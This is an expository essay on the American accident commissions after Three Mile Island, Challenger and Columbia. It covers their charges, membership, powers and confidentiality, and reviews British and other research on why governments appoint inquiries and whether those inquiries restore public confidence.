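# Independent accident commissions: how they restore confidence, permit restart and sometimes force reform

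## Accident commissions and the three American cases

An accident commission is a temporary panel with outside members that a government or agency appoints after a disaster to find the causes and recommend changes. It cannot enforce its recommendations. The best-known American examples followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the losses of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The panels on Three Mile Island and Challenger are usually called the Kemeny Commission and the Rogers Commission, after their chairmen. The one on Columbia was the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or Columbia Board.

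President Ronald Reagan signed the order creating the Rogers Commission on 3 February 1986, six days after Challenger broke apart. The text published by the Reagan Library (1986) gave the commission 120 days to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident and develop recommendations. A written instruction like this, which tells a commission what to investigate and by when, is its charge. The final report was to go to the president and to the head of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the agency that ran the shuttle, but nothing in the commission's tasks obliged either man to follow its advice. The commission, formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), dated its report 6 June, three days past the deadline. *Executive Order 12546* (Reagan, 1986) also required the commission to close 60 days after submitting the report.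 It therefore no longer existed by late summer, and the next shuttle did not fly until September 1988. During those two years, its former members had no official standing as a commission to object to how NASA responded to their recommendations.

### How a commission differs from other inquiries

Companies and agencies routinely investigate their own accidents. They are often the quickest to start, because they already have the data and the engineers who understand the machine. But managers whose decisions may have contributed to the accident also control what comes out about it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote in its preface that NASA appeared to be withholding information from the public for the first several days, and that the agency released much more after the commission suggested it.

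A commission needs help from the agency it is investigating. At the Rogers Commission's suggestion, NASA formed teams of people who had taken no part in the Challenger launch, and these teams supported the commission's panels. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the board had a staff of more than 120 and the help of some 400 NASA engineers. Such a panel is independent, if at all, because outsiders choose the questions and sign the conclusions, even though insiders may well run many of the tests.

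A court has a narrower job than a commission. It decides whether a particular person or company broke the law or owes someone money, under rules of evidence that protect the parties, and its judgment binds them. A commission's conclusions bind nobody, which gives it some freedom. It can let witnesses speak in confidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did most of its work in the open but took frank, off-the-record statements from many people connected with the shuttle, which would be of little use in a trial. A commission can also investigate causes that no lawsuit would reach. An accident's proximate cause is the physical or technical event that produced it; for Columbia, this was a piece of insulating foam that broke the heat protection on the left wing. Its organisational cause is the set of decisions, incentives and structures that let the event happen. The Board put as much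 weight on NASA's history, budgets and changing priorities as on the foam.

Legislative hearings can range as widely as a commission's inquiry, and the members who run them can write laws and cut budgets, which a commission cannot. These members also have voters, parties and sometimes a space centre in their district to consider. After Challenger, Congress agreed to wait for the commission's findings before deciding on any further action of its own. The Rogers Commission stayed out of budgetary matters and said it did not wish to interfere with Congress. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Board read its task more broadly and examined the shuttle program's politics and funding over its whole life.

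The institution most similar to an accident commission is the permanent investigation board, which investigates every serious accident in its field. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose field includes civil aviation, has its investigators, procedures and legal powers in place before a crash happens, so nobody has to decide whether an air disaster deserves an inquiry. Like a commission, it can recommend changes but cannot require them.

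The Columbia Board falls between the two types. After Challenger, NASA wrote procedures for convening such a board, and it used them within two hours of losing the signal from Columbia. But the board was temporary, and NASA created it. Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis* lists Scott Hubbard, then director of a NASA research centre, among the members. The board nonetheless considered itself independent, and accountable to the public, the White House, Congress and the astronauts and their families as well as to NASA. Whether a panel is an outside one seems to be a matter of degree, open to argument in each case.

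### Legitimacy, restart and lasting reform

Legitimacy is acceptance by the public and elected officials that those running a program are entitled to keep running it. Because it is a matter of opinion, a program can have legitimacy without being safe. The shuttle program had plenty of it on the morning Challenger launched with a known flaw in its boosters. The Rogers Commission openly wanted to repair the program's standing as well as its hardware, and its members wrote that full disclosure was part of how to continue "with renewed confidence and determination". Why leaders appoint commissions, and whether confidence returns, are empirical questions that the definition does not settle.

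Restart is the point at which the halted activity may go ahead again, whether or not it returns to its former scale. The shuttle's return to flight in 1988 after the Challenger accident therefore counts as a restart, even though the program had a smaller job than before because Reagan had announced in August 1986 that the shuttle would no longer carry commercial satellites. A restart condition is a recommendation that the program must meet before the activity resumes. The Columbia Board marked each of these recommendations. In *NASA's Space Shuttle Columbia*, the Congressional Research Service counted 15 of them among the board's 29 recommendations.

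For Three Mile Island, "restart" here means the end of the pause that began when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing licences for new ones after the accident. It does not refer to the plant's own reactors. The damaged one, Unit 2, never ran again, and the undamaged Unit 1, which was down for refuelling on the day of the accident, did not return to service until October 1985. The licensing pause is the nearest equivalent to the grounding of the shuttles because it held up a national program and not just one machine. But most reactors that already had licences kept running in 1979, whereas no shuttle flew during the groundings.

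Lasting reform here means a change in organisation, law or oversight that is still in force five years after the commission's report. That date is 30 October 1984 for the Kemeny Commission, 6 June 1991 for the Rogers Commission and 26 August 2008 for the Columbia Board. New hardware does not count because, although a redesigned booster joint may save lives, an agency can install one without changing who has the authority to stop a launch. Five years is arbitrary, but it is longer than a presidential term, so a reform that lasts that long has probably outlasted some of the officials who promised it. An office can meet this test by staying on the organisation chart after it has lost its influence, so its influence has to be checked separately.

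One view is that commissions are damage control. They absorb the anger, find a fault that engineers can fix and hand the program back to the people who were running it. The rival view is that commissions open the way to reform, because findings from credible outsiders give officials the grounds and political cover for changes that the program's managers would have resisted. Under either view, the program should restart, so a restart does little to show which is right. The views differ on how much of the reforms will last after public attention moves on.

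### The three accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Nobody died, and the plant released little radiation. The harm to people nearby was mostly fear and disruption. The governor advised pregnant women and young children close to the plant to leave, and many more households left on their own. President Jimmy Carter created a commission by executive order two weeks after the accident. Its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, sent Carter its final report (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

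Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its solid-fuel booster rockets, and in that morning's cold the seal in one joint of the right-hand booster failed. Hot gas and then flame escaped through the joint and reached the external fuel tank. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold, but the company's senior managers overruled them after NASA managers challenged the advice. Reagan appointed the commission, with William Rogers, a former secretary of state and attorney general, as chairman.

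A piece of foam came off Columbia's external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. Neither the crew nor the ground controllers knew about the breach. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, on 1 February 2003, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The shuttle broke up sixteen minutes before it was due to land. All seven astronauts died, and a helicopter crash killed two more people during the search for debris. This time NASA, rather than the president, convened the board, with Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chairman.

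### Dates and counts

The table outlines each case. The number of members includes the chairman, and the months run from the accident to the restart, rounded to the nearest month.

| | Three Mile Island | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 28 March 1979 | 28 January 1986 | 1 February 2003 |
| Appointment | 11 April 1979 | 3 February 1986 | 1 February 2003 |
| Members | 12 | 13 | 13 |
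| Final report | 30 October 1979 | 6 June 1986 | 26 August 2003 |
| Recommendations | Seven groups, each with several items | 9 | 29 |
| Restart | February 1980 (first low-power licence); August 1980 (first full-power licence) | 29 September 1988 | 26 July 2005 |
| Months to restart | 11 (low power); 17 (full power) | 32 | 30 |

Three Mile Island has two restart dates because the NRC lifted its pause in stages. It first allowed a new reactor to load fuel and run low-power tests, and half a year later it granted a licence for full operation. The full-power date is more comparable to a shuttle launch, because a reactor on low-power tests is not yet supplying electricity commercially.

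The number of recommendations does not measure how much each commission asked for. The Rogers Commission's nine are broad headings, such as safety organisation and flight rate, and most contain several demands. The Columbia Board's 29 are separate items, some as narrow as having two employees present when a compartment is closed up for flight. Troxell explains that the board issued five preliminary recommendations between April and July 2003, later split one of them in two, and added 23 more in the final report. The final list marks all six of the early items as return-to-flight conditions. NASA therefore knew two-fifths of its restart conditions before the report came out, and the first of them more than four months before.

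The commissions were appointed two weeks after Three Mile Island, six days after Challenger and two hours after Columbia. The speed of the Columbia appointment owed a good deal to procedures that NASA drew up after Challenger. The time from accident to report showed no similar trend. It was about seven months for Three Mile Island, a little over four for Challenger and nearly seven for Columbia.

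For the shuttles, most of the wait came after the report, 28 months for Challenger and 23 for Columbia. After the Kemeny report, the NRC took less than four months to issue its first low-power licence and about ten to issue a full-power one. NASA had to redesign the part that had failed before it could fly again, while the reactors awaiting licences in 1979 were not the one that had been damaged. The delays therefore reflect engineering work as well as caution, and the dates alone cannot show how strict each commission was.

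The 30-month figure for Columbia runs to the flight of July 2005. The tank shed foam again on that flight, and although the crew landed safely, NASA did not launch another shuttle until July 2006, 41 months after the accident.

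## Why leaders appoint commissions, and whether public confidence returns

After a fatal accident in a government program, people want to know who is to blame, and whatever the officials in charge say about the cause will sound like a defence. A president or minister who appoints a commission hands the question to outsiders and sets a date for an answer. Decisions that depend on the answer can then wait for it, as Congress waited for the Rogers Commission after Challenger.

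In exchange for this delay, the leader gives up some control over the answer. Most of the evidence on whether the trade works comes from Britain, where the equivalent of an accident commission is the public inquiry. A minister decides whether to set one up, and it may deal with a scandal or a policy failure as well as an accident. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 63 British inquiries launched between 2005 and 2025, up from 41 in the previous twenty years, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*. Twenty-six were under way or announced in January 2026, more than at any earlier time.

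### What leaders hope to gain

In *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama draws on earlier work by Amy Zegart, Kenneth Kitts and others to list leaders' motives for appointing commissions. Some concern the problem itself, such as wanting new ideas, a consensus, or a way around a deadlocked Congress or an obstructive bureaucracy. Others concern the leader's own position, since a commission can provide political cover, relieve public pressure or head off an initiative the leader does not want.

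Kitts (2005) studied five national security commissions, from Pearl Harbor to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and treated them more as a president's response to a political crisis than as fact-finding exercises. Presidents appointed them to calm the crisis, deflect criticism and keep control of policy. This did not always work, because some commissions wrote damning reports that the president had not expected.

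*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) separates several ways in which appointing a commission might protect a leader, in order to test some of them. An appointment may make the government look decisive while taking the subject out of day-to-day politics. It may buy time for anger to fade, an election to pass or the minister to move to another job. It may place the minister among the people asking the questions, and so implicitly outside the group that might have done wrong. It may also block rival investigations by a parliamentary committee or the police, because legal rules and conventions limit what others can do while an inquiry is sitting.

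Tama puts more weight on what a commission can make possible. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), he argues that commissions have a political credibility that the president and Congress lack, which comes from their independence, the standing of their members and, above all, the presence of both parties. A leader can use this credibility to do something unpopular as well as to avoid doing anything. When Social Security, the federal pension program, was running short of money in 1982, a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan gave the Reagan White House and congressional Democrats enough political cover to agree on a compromise. Drawing on more than 50 commissions, Tama argues that they lead to reform more often than their reputation suggests.

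A commission's independence makes it useful, but also makes it a risk to the leader who appoints it. Tama gives the example of the commission President Lyndon Johnson created after the Detroit riots of 1967, led by Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its members blamed white society and its institutions for conditions in the ghettos, and wrote that the country was moving towards two separate and unequal societies. The report embarrassed Johnson by implying that his social programs were not working. It sold more than two million copies but, in Tama's judgement, produced no significant change in policy. Rhett Dawson, who directed the staff of two later commissions, told Tama that creating one is "like watching a hog learning to ice-skate", because the hog will go wherever it wants.

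British scholars have worried about the opposite problem, that ministers have too much control. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) describes the traditional complaint that ministers set the terms of reference, choose the chair, control the resources and can ignore the recommendations. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because leaders have most of their control before a commission starts work and after it finishes. In between, the members decide what to write, and Johnson had little say in that.

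### When governments choose to appoint

Politics, and not only the seriousness of an event, helps predict whether leaders appoint an inquiry. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) used British data from 1984 to 2003 to compare the issues that led to an inquiry with a random draw from 620 issues that did not. Only 6.6 per cent of all the issues led to one. In the study's model, short-term considerations of blame strongly influenced the decision to appoint, as did the amount of press coverage and the government's popularity.

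Governments tend to avoid or even oppose inquiries into failures for which they might have to answer, Sulitzeanu-Kenan writes in *October 7 Attack Necessitates Establishment of State Commission of Inquiry*, a position paper for the Israeli organisation Zulat. He adds that strong public demand and a prominent place on the public agenda have made appointments more likely in the past. He thought an Israeli commission on the October 2023 attack very unlikely because the government might have to answer for the failures, but he still saw merit in continuing to press for one.

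Outside the British system, *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) covers the expert commissions that Chilean governments appointed between 1990 and 2022. The author built a dataset from archives and measured critical events with a global database of news records. Logit models, which estimate how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with circumstances, then related these events to appointments. Governments used commissions more when disapproval of the president was high and when critical events were frequent, but less when events were sustained or severe. The author argues that handing authority to experts helps a government avoid blame only until the experts become a greater risk than the crisis.

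This pattern does not obviously fit the three American accidents, which were all severe by any ordinary standard and were each followed by a panel within two weeks. But severity may be measured differently in a news database, and Chile's expert commissions are a broader group than accident commissions. Who stood to be blamed may also matter. A private utility ran Three Mile Island, and NASA and a contractor made the engineering decisions behind Challenger, so Presidents Carter and Reagan could perhaps appoint outsiders at less risk to themselves than a minister whose own decision was in question. This is a guess based on the British findings, and three cases cannot confirm it. Columbia does not test it, because NASA's procedures already provided for a board and nobody in the White House had to decide whether to appoint one.

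### Whether an appointment quiets the press

British politicians call appointing an inquiry to make trouble go away "kicking the ball into the long grass". Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested whether this reduces newspaper coverage. He studied 40 events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers had appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, but not into the other 22, despite calls for one in the national press. He counted the articles about each event in two broadsheet newspapers over eight weeks, divided into two-week periods.

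Coverage fell steeply in both groups, and not significantly faster after an appointment. If appointments had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 23% of the time (p = .229).

Sulitzeanu-Kenan persuasively explains why so many people believe that appointing an inquiry reduces media coverage. Across all 40 events, the heavier the early coverage, the more sharply it dropped after the first two weeks, with a correlation of .92. Ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the events with the heaviest coverage, so observers see coverage collapse after an appointment and credit the appointment. His own early analysis seemed to show the same effect, but it disappeared once he compared events that led to inquiries with others that had started with more similar coverage.

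The groups were still not perfectly matched, since events with an inquiry began with an average of 56 articles per newspaper per week and the others with about 36, though this gap was not statistically significant in so small a sample. With only 40 events, the study could also have missed a modest effect. It measured the amount of coverage, not its tone, and does not show what happens after eight weeks. The later period matters a lot for accident commissions, because the Kemeny, Rogers and Columbia reports all took much longer than that.

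British ministers, like leaders in the American cases, appointed inquiries quickly. They took an average of 3.8 days, and in eight of the 18 cases they did it within a day, so they were deciding before anyone could know much about the cause.

### Whether people believe the report

The official argument for inquiries is that a disaster damages trust in government, and that only a thorough, public investigation by a credible body can repair it. This is one reason British governments like to appoint judges. Serving or retired judges chaired about two-thirds of the notable inquiries between 1990 and 2005. The political argument is that a minister cleared by a judge can benefit from the judge's authority.

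Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested both versions in his 2006 article. In July 2004 he gave 474 British citizens an online questionnaire and assigned them at random to six groups. All read a newspaper-style story about Nerpo, an invented drug that had harmed patients. He based it on Opren, an arthritis drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths. In the story the health minister had supported the drug's approval, so readers had a reason to blame him.

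To test the effect of the appointment, one group read only the story, and another also learned that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate all aspects of the affair. The two groups held the minister equally responsible (p = .95). The appointment also did not change what people thought of the health department or the drug-safety agency.

The other four groups read the story and a verdict that either cleared or criticised the department. The verdict came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician. The minister gave the favourable speech and the leader of the opposition gave the critical one. Respondents rated how biased the verdict was on a ten-point scale, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed to measure credibility.

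| Verdict on the department | From the judge's inquiry | From a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4.13 | 3.85 |
| Critical | 6.22 | 3.77 |

People found the judge much more credible than the politician only when he criticized the department. When he cleared it, they found him hardly more credible than the minister defending himself. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility, meaning that people judged the inquiry by its conclusion rather than its standing.

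The judge's greater credibility also did not give him greater influence. Readers of a critical verdict held the officials more responsible than readers of a favourable one, by 7.69 to 6.97 on the ten-point scale, but the gap was not significantly larger when the verdict came from the inquiry than when it came from a politician. A minister who appoints a judge for his authority therefore seems to gain no extra influence over public opinion.

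These results have limits. The sample was not representative of the country, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan got the same results after reweighting it by sex and voting intention. He used only one story, and respondents found the critical verdict more accurate than the favourable one regardless of who delivered it. He acknowledged that a story in which the officials looked innocent might have produced a different result. Respondents also answered immediately after reading a paragraph, whereas an accident commission may hold months of hearings before it publishes anything.

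In 2003 the British government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a scientist who had advised the Ministry of Defence. Lawyers and politicians praised Hutton while he was taking evidence, and the press expected his report to damage the government, but when it appeared in January 2004 it was largely favourable. In a YouGov poll at the end of that month, 55 per cent of respondents called the report a whitewash and 26 per cent called it judicious and balanced. A parliamentary committee later suggested to Hutton that he had been "sainted" during the hearings and had become an "establishment lackey" when he reported, and he agreed.

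The same poll found that 54 per cent wanted another judicial inquiry, into the war in Iraq, and 32 per cent did not. People who had just rejected one inquiry's findings wanted a second. Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that many people make up their minds early, from the news, and want an inquiry so that someone with authority will confirm their judgement. This might also explain why critics accept a delay. They expect the commission to side with them, and by the time it disappoints them the government has had months of relief from criticism. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, and it does not fit easily with his later finding that appointing a commission does not speed up the decline in news coverage.

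Later work supports the main result. In *Form and Content* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Holzman-Gazit questioned the same national panel more than once to find out what made people consider a crisis inquiry legitimate. Only some features of the inquiry's design predicted whether people accepted its findings, while the content of the report had a strong and consistent association with acceptance. In a review of this research, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), Sulitzeanu-Kenan concludes that independence and similar features make an inquiry legitimate while it is investigating, but hardly matter to people's opinion of it once they can read the report.

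Independence may still be necessary, because the public might never give a panel of insiders the hearing it gave Hutton before he reported. These findings do suggest that a commission that finds little wrong will have trouble reassuring anyone. They don't mean that a commission should be harsh just to be believed, since a favourable report may be correct.

### Public and official confidence after the three accidents

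By this standard, the American commissions were well placed to be believed, since all three wrote severe reports. But people can believe a report without having confidence in the program it criticises. In the Nerpo experiment, the verdict people found most credible made officials look worse. A commission can earn the public's trust by explaining why the agency had not deserved it. Whether the agency then recovers its own legitimacy probably depends on what it does next. The British experiment did not test whether people would accept the drug's return.

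The Kemeny commission broadly indicted the nuclear industry and its regulators, but its members were sharply divided over a moratorium on building new plants and did not recommend one. A majority of Americans, however, favoured halting construction until public safety could be assured, according to an Associated Press-NBC News poll reported soon afterwards in The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings*. At the time, 91 plants were under construction or had construction licences.

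Some officials were less reassured after the report than before. Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, had opposed a moratorium as recently as that summer. After the report, he said the country needed at least a conditional one, and that without it there would be a tendency "to use Band-Aids where surgery is required". Gary Hart, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on nuclear regulation, said he was troubled that the commission had not recommended a delay, given its other findings. The severity of the report may have helped change Udall's mind, although he could already have been moving that way.

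The NRC began to lift the licensing pause in February 1980, despite both men's doubts and the majority in the poll. The decision belonged to the regulators, who needed enough support in Washington but not a majority of the public. The poll may be compatible with the restart, because respondents who wanted a halt until safety was assured might have thought by February that it was. The question also concerned construction, whereas the NRC was pausing licences for finished reactors. Still, nothing in the poll suggests that the commission had restored confidence by the time Americans answered it.

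The poll cannot show that confidence fell, either. To measure a report's effect, pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question shortly before and after its release, and preferably again at the restart. Otherwise, high support may be unchanged from before the accident. Likewise, if most Americans wanted the shuttle to fly again after the Rogers or Columbia report, the report deserves credit only if fewer had wanted it before the release.

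There is therefore little evidence on how accident commissions affect public confidence. Much of the systematic work comes from one scholar and his colleagues, and the experiment and the newspaper study are both British. This research is mainly about whether people blame a minister or believe an inquiry, rather than whether they would board a shuttle or live near a reactor. Officials' confidence is easier to trace, through votes, budgets and licences. The shuttle flights of 1988 and 2005 are evidence of that official confidence, because NASA, the White House and Congress could resume flights without first finding out whether the public's confidence had returned.

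## Charge, members and powers

Officials shape a commission before it starts work by writing its charge and choosing its members. Carter and Reagan did both by executive order. For the Columbia investigation, NASA used a charter from the contingency plan it had written after Challenger, then rewrote the charter in the first weeks because members of Congress and the Board thought it left NASA in control.

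### What the panels had to find

Carter (1979), in *Executive Order 12130*, asked for "an independent forum to investigate and explain" the accident at Three Mile Island. The members had to examine the accident's technical causes, the role of the utility managing the plant, the emergency response of the NRC and other authorities, the NRC's licensing and inspection of the plant, and whether the public had received accurate and timely information. The fuller wording in their report, headed *The Charge to the Commission*, also included the health of the public and the plant's workers in the technical assessment. They had six months from their first meeting to finish. Carter met them on 25 April, and they dated their report 30 October.

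Reagan gave the Rogers Commission a much shorter charge. His order asked only for causes and recommendations, and didn't mention NASA's management or safety oversight. The members investigated both anyway, and wrote chapters called "The Silent Safety Program" and "Pressures on the System". The short charge may even have helped them, since it didn't rule those subjects out.

NASA's charter for the Columbia Board required it to determine the facts and the "actual or probable causes" and to recommend ways to prevent a similar accident. The charter barred using the investigation to settle culpability, legal liability or discipline. Early versions also set a 60-day limit, which NASA soon dropped.

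None of the three documents included the question of whether the program should continue. Carter limited the review of the NRC's procedures to how the agency had applied them at this one plant, although the members still debated a national moratorium. Reagan answered the question himself for the shuttle. A week after he received the Rogers report, he said that the country must press on with its space program and gave NASA 30 days to explain how it would carry out the recommendations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*.

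The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came closest to the question of the shuttle program's future, because the congressional committees that oversee NASA asked it to review the program from its beginning. *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to the Board's main report, presents that review as a basis for public debate on the question. Nobody had asked the Board to judge what the program's future should be.

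### Who sat on the panels

Carter's order allowed up to twelve members and barred full-time employees of the executive branch. People who knew the nuclear industry from inside could still serve. The members included Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering; Russell Peterson, president of the National Audubon Society, an environmental group; and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown, near the plant. Neither shuttle panel had a member comparable to Trunk, such as a relative of one of the astronauts.

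Reagan turned to outsiders because he worried that people might see a NASA investigation as a whitewash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. But Neil Armstrong, the vice chairman, and Sally Ride had both flown for NASA, and other members came from the Air Force, universities and the aerospace industry. Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had no career in spaceflight.

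The Columbia Board began with eight voting members. NASA's contingency plan reserved seven seats for holders of particular government posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. The seventh seat, for a senior NASA official with no connection to the flight, was vacant. The NASA administrator, Sean O'Keefe, gave it to Scott Hubbard and chose Gehman as chairman. Two more NASA officials joined without votes, one as the Board's executive secretary.

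Only one in eight voting members worked for NASA, but the agency had written the list of posts and picked the chairman. *Hearing Charter* (SpaceRef, 2003), a staff briefing for a joint congressional hearing on 12 February, further objected that the members had plenty of military experience but few had worked much on space programs. They were also all men.

The Board then grew in three steps:

- On 6 February it added Roger Tetrault, the retired head of the engineering company McDermott International.
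- On 15 February it added Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former Air Force secretary.
- On 5 March it added Ride, the physicist Douglas Osheroff and John Logsdon, a specialist in space policy.

Of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's final thirteen members, NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe had personally chosen two, six held seats that NASA's contingency plan assigned to their posts, and five had joined through the Board. The complaint that NASA had chosen its own investigators was therefore much weaker by March 2003, though NASA had still chosen the chairman.

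### Rewriting the Columbia charter

The original charter required the Board to act "in accordance with direction from the NASA Administrator". House Democrats quoted this line in a 6 February letter to President George W. Bush, published by SpaceRef in *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board* (2003). They wanted the Board to report to the president and Congress, with staff from agencies other than NASA, and cited the Rogers Commission as the model.

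NASA revised the charter the same day. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House space subcommittee, wrote to Bush again on 7 February to list his remaining objections. The table compares his list, from SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003), with the final text in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003).

| Subject | After the first revision | Final charter |
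|---|---|---|
| Rules for the investigation | NASA's policies and procedures | Policies and procedures that the Board adopts |
| Schedule and reports | In coordination with the NASA administrator | As the Board thinks appropriate |
| Technical support | NASA's working groups and field centres | The same if the Board wishes, and non-NASA support too |
| Release of information | Under NASA's policies | As the Board thinks appropriate |
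| Final report | A task force of NASA staff drafts it | The task force helps if the Board wishes |
| Task force members | The NASA administrator approves them | The NASA administrator approves them |

Republicans were also unhappy. At the joint hearing, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, accepted that O'Keefe and Gehman sincerely intended the Board to be independent, but objected that the charter did not guarantee it: "The charter's words need to match everyone's intent now to avoid any problems later." O'Keefe amended the charter again that day to remove any requirement that Gehman coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval, according to NASA's *Joint Congressional Hearing Results in Second Charter Amendment for Gehman Board* (2003). He signed the final version on 18 February and let the Board set aside NASA's standard procedures for investigating accidents.

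The Board, like Congress, pressed for changes. In its first week it had proposed a rewrite that would give it its own staff, budget and records, and give the chairman the right to appoint members. It also wanted members to be able to publish dissents. Widnall later told a class at MIT that NASA had at first imagined the Board would work for the agency, find "the widget that failed" and leave. She remembered table-banging and shouting before the matter was settled. The members' standing probably helped them, since NASA would have found it very hard to explain a mass resignation of admirals, generals and professors.

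### Subpoenas, oaths and hearings

Carter ordered federal agencies to give the Kemeny Commission information, but his order did not require the private utility to do the same. Congress then passed a law that let the commission take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Carter signed it on 23 May 1979, six weeks after creating the commission, according to the commission's *Commission Operations and Methodology*. The members then had a little over five months to use these powers.

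Reagan's order had the same gap. It required the heads of federal agencies to supply information, which covered NASA but not a private contractor such as Morton Thiokol. Only Congress could have given the commission power to compel the company.

The Columbia charter gave the Board the right to take testimony and to impound property and records, and it ordered every part of NASA to cooperate, but it did not mention subpoenas either. The Board also controlled the data and hardware that NASA had locked up in the first hours, and nobody could release an item unless Gehman approved a formal request. These powers were strong inside NASA and among contractors who depended on its business, but they would have been weaker against a company with nothing to lose by refusing.

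The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held ten public hearings between March and June 2003, which Gehman described as board meetings that the public could watch. The Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003) records that he asked the first witness, the director of the Johnson Space Center in Houston, to affirm that his information would be accurate and complete to the best of his knowledge. Most witnesses were senior managers, engineers and outside experts. The people who had decided during the flight what to do about the foam strike mostly gave their accounts in private.

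### The promise of confidentiality

The Board borrowed its method from military safety investigations. An investigator recorded each interview, and the witness signed the transcript to confirm its accuracy but did not take an oath. Only the thirteen members and a few authorised staff could read these privileged statements, which were exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The collection contained 287 documents totalling 6,300 pages.

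The members reasoned that people who have made mistakes, or who know of someone else's, often keep quiet for fear of dismissal or prosecution. Gehman went further in April 2003, saying that his Board would understand NASA's decisions in a way the Rogers Commission never could (Spaceflight Now, *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public*, 2003). He added that nothing a witness said in confidence would enter the report unless investigators could corroborate it, so an employee could not use the Board to settle a grudge.

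The Challenger inquiry provides evidence for both open and confidential testimony. Morton Thiokol engineers testified in public about the night managers overruled them. The country learned of the most damaging decision in the case this way, so Gehman was too dismissive of open testimony. But the company then moved two of these witnesses to other duties, and Rogers publicly rebuked it for doing so. A NASA engineer who remembered this in 2003 had good reason to want a promise of confidentiality.

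The Board's promise of confidentiality limited what the public could learn and check. Linda Ham, who chaired the team that managed Columbia's mission from the ground, did not testify at any of the public hearings, and anything she told the Board in confidence would stay private. Readers of the report could not check the interviews behind its account of NASA's culture, and had to trust the Board's judgement of which witnesses were right. A true statement that nobody could corroborate would also not have reached the public.

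Congress objected to being denied access to the privileged interviews. According to SpaceNews, Gehman first told members of the House Science Committee that they would see information from the interviews, then wrote to say they would not. Gordon replied that Congress routinely handles secret national security material and could protect these statements too. The Board eventually opened its other files to congressional staff and gave the oversight committees limited access to the statements under a written agreement.

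The Board was weakest on personal accountability. Widnall told her class that the Air Force runs two investigations after an accident, a confidential one to find causes and a public one that can lead to a court martial. The Board set out to conduct both an accident investigation and a safety investigation, but decided not to assign formal blame or determine legal liability. It left personal responsibility to NASA's leaders and the congressional committees, and promised to notify them of any evidence of crime or wilful negligence. But NASA's leaders had an interest in the outcome, and the committees could see the interviews only on restricted terms.

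On balance, the promise of confidentiality seems reasonable for a panel trying to learn how an organisation went wrong, provided that someone else will actually judge individuals. Nobody can measure how much more candid it made witnesses, because they did not also testify in public about the same events. A promise is also less secure than a law. Canada protects witness statements by statute, and the TSB (2018), the country's permanent transportation investigation board, explains that nobody may knowingly pass on a statement unless the law allows it or the witness agrees in writing. The Columbia Board had to rely on NASA's safety policy, the courts' respect for such privilege and its own agreement with Congress.

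### Staff, money and data

The Kemeny Commission had the least financial connection to the organisations it investigated. The Department of Energy and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare provided its funds and support, and its chairman hired the staff. The Energy Department had an interest in nuclear power, but it neither ran nor licensed the plant.

On paper, the Rogers Commission was much more exposed to NASA's influence. Reagan's order made the NASA administrator responsible for its funds, facilities and staff, and one of the two recipients of its report. The House Democrats who praised the commission's independence in 2003 did not mention this. They cited its staff of about fifty, in which the only NASA employees were in administrative support. A panel may therefore be freer in practice than under the terms of its charge.

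NASA gave the Columbia Board a separate budget, which Gehman controlled. A contractor supplied its support staff and technical experts, and a team led by a Navy nuclear engineer advised the members on when to check NASA's analysis independently. NASA still administered the money that paid members from outside government. The Board had decided that all its members should be full-time federal employees, partly to protect them from lawsuits. The decision also affected whether the Board had to meet in public, because the federal law that requires advisory committees to do so does not apply to panels made up entirely of such employees.

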